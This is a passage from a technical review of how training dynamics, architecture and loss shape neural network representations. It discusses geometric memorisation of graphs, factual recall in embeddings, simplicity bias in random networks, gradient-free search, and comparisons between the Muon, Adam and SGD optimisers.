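| Chain | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 3-regular | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

In the eight-step variant, the network received a walk through the graph and predicted the next node at every position. Its input could therefore include several nodes in order, but the current node was always enough to predict a correct next node. The 3-regular graphs had two-way edges in this variant.

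The pattern does not depend on attention or depth. A model with only an embedding table and a linear output layer scored 0.55 on small-world graphs and −0.01 on chains.

### Interchangeable nodes

Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to how interchangeable the nodes are. All nodes in a cycle have equivalent positions, so many arrangements of the vectors fit the task equally well, and these arrangements need not reflect distance in the graph. The shortcuts in a small-world graph give each node a distinctive position, which rules out many of these arrangements.

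Their own results fit this explanation only partly. Removing the shortcuts from the small-world graph makes all 60 nodes interchangeable, but the correlation fell only from 0.66 to 0.56. Symmetry does not prevent a ring either, since a circle is as symmetric as a cycle, and this kind of symmetry is why the months form a circle. Conversely, no two nodes of the one-way chain are interchangeable, yet it scored no better than the cycle. Reddy and colleagues reply that the chain's nodes are interchangeable for the task, even if they are not in the graph.

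This reply is correct for a network with untied embeddings, where nothing in the training links a node as an input to the same node as an output. Shuffling the outputs of a one-way cycle, such as the week in which each day is followed by the next, then leaves the learning problem unchanged. Training therefore does not favour placing any two inputs closer together than any other two, whatever the network's depth, optimiser or weight decay. The same is true of a chain, apart from its two ends.

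Tied embeddings supply that link, so the two-layer tied network could learn a hexagon from one-way edges. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' small transformer, which also formed a geometry from one-way edges, had tied embeddings too. Reddy and colleagues describe their network as GPT-2-style but do not say whether its embeddings were tied. If they were untied, the result for one-way cycles and chains was inevitable.

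### Edges in both directions

Singular values may reconcile more of the results, though neither team tested this inference. The matrix of a one-way cycle moves each node to the next position without stretching anything, so all its singular values are equal. Learning strong modes first, or keeping only the leading ones, would therefore not favour the slow waves that would form a ring.

With edges in both directions, the singular values differ. The slow waves become stronger than most others, but the zigzag waves, which give a node and its neighbours opposite values, are just as strong. Adding a second neighbour on each side weakens the zigzags, because they give nodes two steps apart the same value. The strengths for 60 nodes, scaled so that the constant wave has strength 1, are as follows.

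| Ring of 60 nodes | Strength of slowest waves | Strength of strongest zigzag | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way cycle | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Two-way cycle | 0.995 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Two-way, two neighbours on each side | 0.986 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The correlation rises as the slow waves gain an advantage over the zigzags. The nodes are fully interchangeable in all three rings, so this advantage explains a difference between the rings that interchangeability cannot. The two-way cycle is still not a success, however. Adding a reversed copy of each edge raised the correlation by only about 0.11, so edge direction explains little of the gap between cycles and small-world graphs.

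Zigzags might have hidden a ring from the distance measure. A strong zigzag would place neighbours farther apart than other pairs, but in the one-way runs they were about 4% closer together. In the two-way cycle, if the network kept only the slowest waves and the equally strong zigzags, every second node would lie on one ring and the remaining nodes on another. Distances would then follow the graph only for pairs an even number of steps apart. The calculated correlation would still be above 0.5, so the measure would have detected this arrangement.

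Reddy and colleagues' measure would miss a less selective geometry. If the network kept every wave in proportion to its strength, nodes two steps apart would have a cosine similarity of about 0.33, and all other pairs would be within 0.07 of zero. The correlation would be below 0.1, although a probe could still pick out the slow waves and recover the ring. This is geometric memory under Noroozizadeh and colleagues' wider definition, but almost no geometry by Reddy and colleagues' measure. The score of 0.15 is too low for a clean ring, but there could still be a ring among many other directions.

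### What the distance scores capture

One-way edges also complicate the scoring. Reddy and colleagues measured distance along the arrows, so in a cycle of 60 a node is one step from its successor and 59 from its predecessor, even though a perfect circle puts both equally close. If the score counted every pair in both directions, the two errors would cancel and any arrangement would score zero. The published figures fit a calculation that counts each pair once. Under that calculation, a perfect ring would score about 0.75 on the cycle and a straight line would score 1 on the chain. The scores of 0.04 are therefore evidence that the vectors did not follow the graph.

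The high score for small-world graphs also needs careful interpretation. The network must make the same predictions for two nodes with the same successors, which tends to pull their last-layer vectors together even if it stores its facts in a lookup table. In a graph with two-way edges, any two nodes that share a successor are at most two steps apart, so this pull alone produces some correlation with graph distance.

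On the ring with two neighbours on each side, each node shares successors with eight others. If the vectors reflected only these overlaps and the remaining pairs were in random order, the correlation would be about 0.35 for the ring and 0.09 for the two-way cycle. The measured values are higher, at 0.56 and 0.15, but much of the difference between the two graphs comes from overlaps that the task imposes. Reddy and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this. A lookup table that shared no parameters between nodes scored 0.21 on small-world graphs, a third of the transformer's 0.63.

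Shared successors are also a form of statistical redundancy. In a small-world graph, if A connects to B and B connects to C, then A is more likely than chance to connect to C, so some edges help predict others. Long cycles and chains have no such triangles. The clearest geometry in these experiments therefore appeared where the data already contained local structure. This supports the view that geometry comes from structure in the data more than the view that training favours geometry even for arbitrary facts.

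### The two set-ups side by side

The most direct comparison is between the two teams' transformers trained on cycles.

| | Set-up that gave a ring | Set-up that gave none |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the cycle | 15 | 60, also 16 and 150 |
| Edges | Both directions, also one | One direction, also both |
| Transformer layers | 1 | 8 |
| Width | 32 | 128 in the main runs |
| Embeddings | Tied | Not stated |
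| Starting size of embeddings | 0.02 | Not stated |
| Optimiser | AdamW, weight decay 0.01 | AdamW, weight decay 0.1 |
| Vectors examined | Input embeddings | Every layer, mainly the last |
| Evidence | Similarity between nodes, plots | Correlation with graph distance |

Some of these differences probably matter little. Cycle size does not explain the one-way results, since the 16-node cycle scored −0.02. The choice of layer does not either, since the input embeddings of the 60-node cycle scored only 0.06. Depth is also a weak explanation, because Noroozizadeh and colleagues' twelve-layer transformers grouped the nodes of each path in a path-star, and shallow models failed on Reddy and colleagues' chains.

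Explicit pressures were, if anything, stronger where no ring appeared. Weight decay was ten times higher there, and narrowing the network to 32 dimensions, too few to give 60 nodes separate directions, still left the one-way cycle with a correlation of only 0.05. Narrowing had a large effect on 3-regular graphs, whose correlation was 0.28 at a width of 256 and 0.62 at 32. Small-world graphs stayed between 0.62 and 0.65 at every width. Narrowing therefore strengthened geometry in the 3-regular graphs, which have some uneven structure, but did not create it in the one-way cycle, which has none.

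Tying and the starting size of the embeddings are stronger candidates. In Noroozizadeh and colleagues' linear network, large starting embeddings combined with a low learning rate produced a lookup table on the same cycle that otherwise gave a geometry. Reddy and colleagues varied neither factor and did not test path-stars, which provide the most striking opposing evidence. Their star graph has only a hub and its immediate neighbours, with no long arms, so the rank correlation is undefined.

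The two results are compatible as general claims. Reddy and colleagues show that perfect memorisation does not guarantee an arrangement that follows graph distance. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' lookup table is another example, and they claim only that a geometry tends to form. How common this tendency is remains in dispute. The most informative missing experiment would be to train tied and untied networks on the same two-way cycles, from small and large starting embeddings, and apply both teams' measures.

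### Storing answers in the embedding

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* studies a different kind of structure, using facts of the form "subject, relation, answer", such as a person, "birthplace" and a city. Each of N subjects has one answer for each of R relations, and all relations share the same N possible answers. In the experiments, N was 4,096, and the researchers matched subjects with answers at random, separately for each relation.

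A network with fixed random embeddings must store these facts in its other weights. It usually stores most of them in the MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. A network with trainable embeddings can instead put all of a subject's answers into that subject's vector. The MLP then only has to select the answer to the current question.

The paper proves that this can work with a simple construction. It gives each possible answer a code made of +1s and −1s, and a subject's embedding is a row of R blocks, each containing the code for one of its answers. For each entry v in a block, the MLP computes ReLU(v − f) − ReLU(−v − f), where f is 0 for the block that the question asks about and at least 2 for the others. The result is v when f = 0 and zero when f ≥ 2, so the requested block passes through unchanged and every other block becomes all zeros. Adding the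 blocks together therefore gives the code for the requested answer.

The codes can be short because they must be distinguishable but need not be perpendicular. Random codes of length 6 log₂ N are enough, so 4,096 answers need codes of only 72 entries. The embedding width therefore grows as R log N, and doubling the number of subjects adds only six entries to each block.

A one-layer transformer learned a similar arrangement during training, at smaller widths than the construction uses. With learned embeddings, a width of 128 was enough to memorise every fact for up to 16 relations, whereas frozen embeddings required a width of 512 for 16 relations. In a second experiment, which used eight relations, the researchers increased the number of subjects, N, from 128 to 32,768 and searched for the smallest width that gave 95% accuracy. That width grew with log N when the embeddings were learned.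 When they were frozen, it grew roughly in proportion to N if the MLP had a fixed size, and roughly in proportion to the square root of N if the MLP grew with the embeddings.

Three further tests support the claim that the embeddings hold the answers:

- A linear readout for each relation recovered the answers almost perfectly from the embeddings of subjects that the researchers had not used to fit it. With frozen embeddings, it did no better than chance.
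- The researchers froze the trained MLP, drew a completely new set of random facts, and used the readouts to calculate embeddings that should contain the new answers. The network answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, so its MLP had learned to select answers and not just to store particular ones.
- At a width of 48, too narrow for all the facts, the network got 59% of them right. In 84% of its errors, it gave the subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 0.37% by chance. A frozen network with similar accuracy made this mistake in 39% of its errors.

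The embeddings list each subject's direct answers and do not have to reflect how many steps separate two subjects, so this structure is not a map like the ring or the path-star clusters. With 16 random links from each subject, nearly every subject is within a few steps of every other, so distance carries little information anyway. With learned embeddings, the network also answered chains of up to four relations, such as the mother of someone's wife, almost perfectly if it wrote down each intermediate answer. When it had to answer directly, accuracy fell sharply as the chains got longer and the number of relations grew. Structured embeddings therefore did not give this network the shortcut that the path-star transformers found.

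### Does limited capacity explain it after all?

The saving in width seems to bring back an explicit pressure. With 16 relations and a width of 128, a network with frozen embeddings got only 7% of the facts right, while one with trainable embeddings got them all. A lookup table in the other weights either did not fit or was too hard to find. Moving the answers into the embeddings was the only option that worked, so no implicit preference is needed to explain why the network did so.

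The result in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* concerns where a network has capacity more than how much it has in total. The paper's construction has about as many parameters as a lookup table, so a small MLP would favour it over the table, but a limit on the total number of weights would not.

Capacity also fails to explain the result in wider networks. At a width of 512, the frozen network memorised everything, so a lookup table fitted. Yet with trainable embeddings, the linear readout was near-perfect at every width large enough to memorise the facts. The network stored answers in its embeddings even when a lookup table would have fitted. This repeats, on a much larger set of facts, what Noroozizadeh and colleagues found when they made the same comparison on small graphs. It does not isolate an implicit pressure, however, because all the networks in the larger experiment trained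 with a weight decay of 0.1 and the researchers did not try removing it.

The facts share very little structure. Within a relation, no two subjects have the same answer, so each fact rules out one option for the others. For 4,096 subjects, this rule shortens the list of answers from 49,152 bits to about 43,250, or by 12%. Knowing the answers for one relation doesn't help predict those for another. But the facts have a common format. Every subject appears in R facts, every relation uses the same answers, and every question asks for one item from a subject's set. An MLP that selects answers uses this format, which is why it also works on new facts.

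The researchers also fitted linear readouts to the internal activations of pretrained language models. On T-REx, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia, the readouts ranked the correct answer first for 53% to 55% of new subjects, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. But real facts are often related. Someone's citizenship, for example, helps predict the languages they speak, so a readout can get an answer right by using a related fact. Random facts don't help predict each other, so only the experiments that used them show that the embedding contained the answer itself.

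## Does the pressure lie in the dynamics, or in the architecture and loss?

The networks in these memory experiments all learned by some form of gradient descent, so the experiments cannot show whether gradient descent arranged the embeddings. An implicit pressure could also come from the architecture and the loss. If nearly all the weight settings that fit the data shared some property, almost any search that found a fit would find one with that property. The tied two-layer network is an extreme case, since the hexagon has the lowest loss on the six-node ring. For larger networks, the evidence for this view comes from networks trained without gradient descent or not trained at all.

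### Networks with random weights

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) gave small networks random weights and examined the functions these untrained networks computed. The simplest networks took two coordinates and returned one number, so each function could be shown as a greyscale picture. They measured each function's complexity by the frequencies it contained, by the order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and by how well it compressed, and the three measures agreed closely.

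Virtually every ReLU network with random weights computed a simple function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. ReLU networks can compute complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling almost never produces. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, however, complexity rose steeply as the networks became deeper or their weights larger. Residual connections reduced complexity, and width had no effect. Transformers with random weights also produced simple sequences.

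As a counter-example, the team built a network with no preference for low frequencies. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, then deliberately changed the preference for simple functions. They defined an activation function by about 50 adjustable points. In each round of the search, they trained a fresh network with the current function, then adjusted the points to lower the network's error on held-out data. For image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended at a smooth variant of it and gained very little. When the same networks were trained with squared error to predict the class number as a quantity, irregular activations did clearly better because they let the networks learn more complex functions. On 16 tabular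 datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activations closed the gap. Learned activations could also remove the delay in grokking. The preference of ReLU networks for simple functions therefore suits some tasks and hinders others, and changing the activation function can alter it while the network is still trained by gradient descent.

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) makes the preference precise for networks with discrete weights that compute logical functions. The probability that random weights compute a given function falls exponentially with the length of its shortest formula of a standard type. Weight decay strengthens this preference, so the explicit and implicit pressures favour the same functions here.

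But random weights have to be drawn from some distribution, and Mingard found that a larger spread in the initial weights can weaken the preference for simple functions so much that networks generalise badly. This preference therefore depends partly on how the weights are initialised, even though it looks like a property of the architecture.

### Searching by guesswork

A bias in untrained networks matters for learning only if it persists in networks that fit the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this with searches that use no gradients. The simplest, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. With very small training sets, these networks reached test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the implicit regularisation usually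 credited to optimisers does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison between SGD and guess-and-check and found that much of the agreement came from the starting weights. They collected 2,000 small convolutional networks that had fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When each weight started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess-and-check 82.8%. With the smaller weights of standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess-and-check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of their ReLU network leaves its predicted classes unchanged.

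Large starting weights hurt SGD because they produce large logits. As soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, its loss is tiny and the gradient almost vanishes, so training stops with a decision boundary close to the examples. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess-and-check, which already fit all the training images. In almost every case, this further training raised test accuracy. SGD therefore adds its own bias toward some of the networks that make no training errors.

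Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Widening them improved SGD but left guess-and-check about the same, so they conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and made SGD worse or no better, which they attribute to the architecture.

This division may not carry over to other tasks. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, for matrix factorisation, guess-and-check generalises worse as width grows and better as depth grows. The image experiments also had to use very few training examples, because random labelling would match 16 binary labels only about once in 65,536 tries, and each further example would double the number of tries.

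### Counting the ways to compute a function

Guesswork can generalise because far more parameter settings compute a function that needs few neurons than one that needs them all. Suppose a network has ten hidden neurons, each with two incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight, and each of these 40 numbers can be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose also that two neurons are enough to compute the true function. If those two neurons have the right eight numbers and the other eight neurons have outgoing weights of zero, the network computes the true function whatever the remaining 24 numbers are. At least 3²⁴ settings, about 282 billion, therefore compute it. If a function instead needs a particular value for each of the 40 numbers, the only other settings that compute it are those that reorder the neurons, so there are at most 10! settings, about 3.6 million.

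At least one in 3¹⁶ settings, or about one in 43 million, therefore computes the true function. A network that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs has a chance below 0.9²⁰⁰, about one in 1.4 billion, of fitting 200 random examples. So, averaged over training sets, fewer than about 3% of the networks that fit all 200 examples will be wrong that often, even though no step of the search selects for simplicity.

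Earlier proofs of this kind mostly needed discrete weights. With continuous weights, an outgoing weight is exactly zero with probability zero, so the counting argument fails. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) fix this by showing that a whole neighbourhood of weight settings computes nearly the same function. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly from all those with bounded weights that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most wdWD/n, up to logarithmic and other minor factors. A version of the theorem holds even when an adversary has corrupted some training labels and the network must fit those too.

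But the bound grows with W, so it does not explain Neyshabur and colleagues' finding that widening a network lowers its test error. It shows that oversized networks can generalise without help from the optimiser, but not that they generalise as well as trained ones.

### Simple functions with disordered interiors

All of these results concern the functions networks compute, rather than their internal representations. The counting argument works because the hidden layer can vary freely. In the ten-neuron example, eight neurons have arbitrary incoming weights and respond to the input in arbitrary ways, and random fits tend to compute a simple function because so many of these disordered networks compute it. A typical random fit would therefore have a hidden layer that is mostly noise. The same freedom that lets guesswork explain generalisation well makes it a poor explanation of structured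 representations.

Mingard's thesis describes a similar limit. In wide networks, SGD gives results close to those of sampling from the functions that fit the training data, weighted by how often random weights produce each one. This approximation breaks down when the network learns features, meaning that its internal representation changes substantially during training, so it is least reliable for the networks whose representations most need explaining.

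Architecture and loss can still constrain a representation in another way. Nielsen, Gresele and Dittadi, in *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity through Identifiability*, describe a theorem about a broad class of models that predict labels or tokens. If two such models assign the same likelihood to the observations, and a further condition holds, their representations are equal up to a linear transformation, regardless of the search method that found them.

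A linear transformation such as the matrix Q can flatten the months' circle almost to a line, but it cannot bend a line into a circle. On this account, the architecture and loss would determine which patterns are present, and something else would determine their relative sizes. The theorem also requires equal likelihoods, which separately trained networks only approximate.

### The evolved skull

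Kumar and colleagues' two skull-drawing networks are the most vivid evidence that how a network reaches a solution affects its representation. They converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that computed the same picture, then gave that architecture new random weights and trained it by SGD to reproduce the picture. The architecture could therefore hold the evolved network's representation, but SGD produced a different one.

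Left–right symmetry appeared in an early layer of the evolved network and persisted, but it appeared only at the output of the trained network. Changing one weight in the evolved network often altered something recognisable, such as how far the mouth opened, while changes to the trained network's weights distorted the skull incoherently. Kumar and colleagues examined other combinations of neurons and moved the weights in random directions, and confirmed that the disorder was not just an effect of looking at individual neurons. They also found it in networks that used only ReLUs.

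But Picbreeder differed from SGD in more than its lack of gradients, because people chose which pictures to breed with no target in mind, and evolution could add neurons along the way. Kumar and colleagues do not blame SGD alone, and they expect evolution towards one fixed target to produce similar disorder. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) suggests that such disorder arises because training usually finds a patchwork solution first, and once that solution predicts well enough, there is little pressure to unify its pieces.

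If this is right, the training dynamics affect the representation here but do not favour order. With the memorised graphs, by contrast, gradient descent produced more order than the task seemed to need. Drawing a picture from coordinates and memorising a list of edges are very different tasks, and a single preference for ordered representations would not explain both results.

### Changing only the optimiser

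Comparisons between optimisers come closer to showing whether the pressure lies in the dynamics. Muon, now common in training large language models, treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole, whereas Adam works weight by weight. Muon keeps the gradient's directions but sets all its nonzero singular values to one, so the weights move as fast along weak directions as along strong ones.

The two-by-two table with a missing entry shows how much this can matter. The known entries are 4, 2 and 2, and plain gradient descent on a single matrix left the missing bottom right entry at zero. Muon equalises the singular values of each update, which mixes the entries, so its first update lowers the missing entry and raises the other three by the same amount. With very small steps and no momentum, the missing entry remains the negative of the top left one and ends at −4.

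| Training from zero or tiny weights | Missing entry | Sum of squares | Nuclear norm | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix, gradient descent | 0 | 24 | 5.66 | 4.83 |
| Two factors, gradient descent | About 1 | 25 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| One matrix, Muon | −4 | 40 | 8.94 | 4.47 |

All three tables fit the known entries perfectly, and each does best on a different measure. Changing only the architecture (first and second rows) or only the optimiser (first and third rows) changes which fit training selects, so in this example the pressure comes from the combination of architecture and optimiser.

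The optimiser can also change the representation without changing the function. In the two-layer linear network, suppose the layers of the mode of strength 4 start at a = 3 and b = 0.1. Gradient descent takes them to about 3.24 and 1.23. Idealised Muon moves both layers by the same amount, which keeps a − b constant, and takes them to about 3.92 and 1.02. In both cases the product is 4 and the loss is zero, but the hidden activations along this mode are 21% larger after Muon. The results differ only because the layers started unbalanced. If they had started small and equal, both methods would have ended at 2 and 2.

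Studies of fact storage have so far focused on the order in which facts are learned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, analyse a matrix trained with cross-entropy to store facts as associations between fixed, perpendicular embeddings. With gradient descent, the loss on a fact is inversely proportional to the product of its frequency and the training time, so a fact that is a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as long to learn equally well. With Muon, the losses on all the facts fall exponentially at nearly the same rate.

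The same analysis shows when the optimiser's route can stop affecting the solution. If each question always has the same answer, the loss approaches zero only as the scores grow without limit, and different optimisers can grow them in different proportions. If some labels are random, the loss has a minimum at finite scores, and every solution at that minimum makes the same predictions. Label noise therefore makes the loss determine some of what the dynamics would otherwise determine, much as label smoothing did for the untied network on the ring.

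Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns Facts Better*, consider facts that combine a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital". When there are more subjects than relations, gradient descent learns what depends on the relation before it learns what depends on the subject. The ratio of the two learning times grows with the square root of the number of subjects divided by the number of relations, so with 64 subjects and 16 relations it is about two. An idealised Muon brings the ratio close to one. With an idealised Adam, the ratio depends on the coordinates, so replacing one set of perpendicular embeddings with another can lengthen the delay, remove it or reverse the order. This replacement doesn't essentially change which facts the network can store, so its effect must come from the dynamics.

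Both analyses fix the embeddings, however, so the model can only learn an associative memory, which works as a lookup table. They show that the optimiser affects how the table fills up, but they cannot show whether it affects the choice between a lookup table and a geometric representation.

Larger networks trained with different optimizers do learn different representations. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained image classifiers and language models with different optimizers, keeping the architecture, data and training budget the same. The hidden states of networks trained with Muon had a consistently higher effective rank than those of networks trained with Adam and, in the image models, SGD. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal losses, so some of the difference could reflect how far training had progressed. In a simple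 one-layer model, however, they prove that Muon produces the higher effective rank even at the same training loss.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with six optimisers, including Adam and Muon, using the same initial weights and the same text in the same order. The same passages soon became hard for all the models. After 2,000 steps, changing the optimiser mostly raised or lowered the loss on all passages by a similar amount, and a measure of agreement with Adam (maximum 1) stayed above 0.95 for the other five. Training on text from a different source could break this pattern. Yet the models' weights and hidden states had low similarity across optimisers.

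This is close to the comparison that the dispute needs, and it favours the view that the route taken in training shapes the representation. The data largely determined what was easy to predict, and changing the optimiser changed how the network encoded it. But the optimisers reached different average losses, and even the same loss on a passage would not mean the same predictions, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability given to the token that actually came next. The meaning of "low similarity" also depends on the measure. For example, rotating a representation changes its coordinates but not the distances between its points. Simon and colleagues point out that other comparisons find similar representations in large models trained quite differently. They list the question of which similarity measures stay stable across training set-ups as an open problem.

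The optimiser and the loss can also interact. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained small transformers on related tasks of moving different numbers of steps around a cycle. Under squared error, SGD learned a representation shared across the tasks, but Muon did not, and Adam also seemed not to. Under cross-entropy, neither SGD nor Muon appeared to learn a shared representation, and SGD's loss eventually exploded. If this result holds more widely, the pressure cannot in general be attributed to the dynamics or the loss alone, because changing either one can remove the preference for a shared representation.

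### Rewriting the preference as a penalty

An implicit pressure is not written into the objective, but it may be possible to add a penalty that has the same effect. In linear regression, that penalty is the distance from the starting weights. If every implicit pressure had an equivalent penalty, explicit and implicit pressures would differ only in whether someone had written the penalty into the objective.

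Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to recover the formula from a trained network. They assume that the final weights minimise the loss plus an unknown penalty, so the gradients of the loss and the penalty must cancel at those weights. One can calculate the loss gradient, propose a family of penalties, and choose the penalty whose gradient comes closest to cancelling it.

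In the model with two weights, suppose training starts at (0, 0) and stops early at (0.9, 1.8). The output is 4.5 instead of 5, and the negative gradient of the loss is (0.5, 1). The gradient of a weight penalty with λ ≈ 0.56 cancels this exactly. Retraining with that penalty ends at the same weights, so early stopping and weight decay are equivalent here.

If training starts at (1, 0) and stops with a tenth of the initial error left, the weights are (1.72, 1.44). Although the best weight penalty, with λ = 0.37, now accounts for 84% of the squared gradient, retraining with it ends at about (0.93, 1.86) rather than at the original weights. Rudoler and colleagues therefore distinguish closely matching the gradients from recovering the original model, and they propose retraining as a separate test. Their method recovered known penalties and the effect of early stopping, and they used it to estimate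 how strongly dropout acts like weight decay in deep networks.

The method cannot detect a preference that only selects among perfect fits. The loss gradient is zero at both (1, 2) and (5, 0), so the estimated penalty is zero too, even though the starting point determined which one training reached. A second version of the method uses how each update departs from the loss gradient, but plain gradient descent with tiny steps never departs from it. The method is better suited to removable components, such as dropout or early stopping, than to the kind of pressure that might lead a network to learn a geometry instead of a lookup table.

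For some networks, no fixed penalty can predict where gradient descent ends on every dataset. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) examine this in *Limitation of Characterizing Implicit Regularization by Data-independent Functions*, where the penalty is a function of the initial and final weights. Suppose two sets of weights, p and q, both fit datasets A and B perfectly, and that from the same start, training on A ends at p and training on B ends at q. The penalty must be lower at p than at q to explain the first result, but higher at p to explain the second. A penalty equal at both would avoid the contradiction but could not predict which one training reaches.

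Zhang, Xu and colleagues give recipes for building networks with a single hidden neuron in which such conflicts occur, and extend one recipe to more neurons. Some of their examples rule out every penalty that does not depend on the data. If the penalty may depend on the data, one always exists, because we can set it to zero where training ends and one everywhere else, but such a penalty explains nothing.

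They also cite Razin and Cohen's 2020 result for deep linear networks that fill in missing entries. In a two-by-two table, norms can grow while the rank falls. The top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right is 0, and the top left is missing. The usual norm penalties would keep the missing entry small. But suppose the table is a product of matrices and its determinant starts positive. Under gradient descent with balanced layers and tiny steps, a singular value shrinks more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so the determinant never changes sign.

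A perfect fit has a determinant of −1, so the network, whose determinant stays positive, can only approach a perfect fit. The determinant is the product of the top left and bottom right entries minus the product of the other two. That second product is close to 1, so when the bottom right entry falls to 0.01, the top left entry must rise to about 100 to keep the determinant positive. As the error vanishes, the top left entry must grow without limit, and every norm grows with it. Meanwhile, the table becomes almost rank one, because its second singular value shrinks towards zero. No penalty on a norm could produce this outcome, and it need not occur if training starts with a negative determinant.

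The distinction between explicit and implicit pressures therefore holds only in networks where no fixed addition to the loss could reproduce the effect of the path that training takes. If a penalty reproduces that effect exactly, the two differ just in how they are described. The choice of a ReLU is harder to classify. Engineers specify it explicitly, but most did not choose it for its bias toward simple functions, whereas Teney, Jiang and colleagues tuned their activation functions for this kind of effect.

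### A comparison at equal loss

An experiment could separate the two views by fixing the data, loss and architecture, varying only the search method, and comparing representations at equal loss. The small rings suit this test because a network with a middle layer can store them either as a lookup table or as a geometry. The searches would include gradient descent, Adam, Muon and at least one gradient-free method, each run from both small and large starting weights.

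Guess-and-check is feasible only for the smallest ring. If random networks ranked the candidates at random, about one in 11 million would put both neighbours first for every node of a six-node ring, and about one in 2 × 10³⁰ would do so for a 15-node ring. For larger rings, one could start from a network that already fits and take random steps, keeping only those that leave the loss below a set level. This walk would drift towards the arrangements most common among networks that fit.

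Equal loss also needs a careful definition, because a network with no errors can lower its cross-entropy just by scaling up its logits. Peleg and Hein found that the choice of scale can reverse a conclusion. At a fixed loss, wider random networks did better under the correction used by Chiang and colleagues and worse under Peleg and Hein's own. Comparing networks with the same predicted probabilities would avoid most of this problem.

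If the random walk also arrived at orderly embeddings, we would not need gradient descent to explain them, and the architecture and loss would be more likely causes. According to the counting argument, the walk probably would not arrive at them, because far more settings of the embeddings are disordered than orderly, and a flexible middle layer can store the edges for almost any of them. If order appeared with every gradient-based optimiser but not in the random walk, the likely cause would be something the optimisers share. If it appeared with gradient descent but not with Muon, the likely cause would be the tendency to learn strong directions first, which Muon largely removes.
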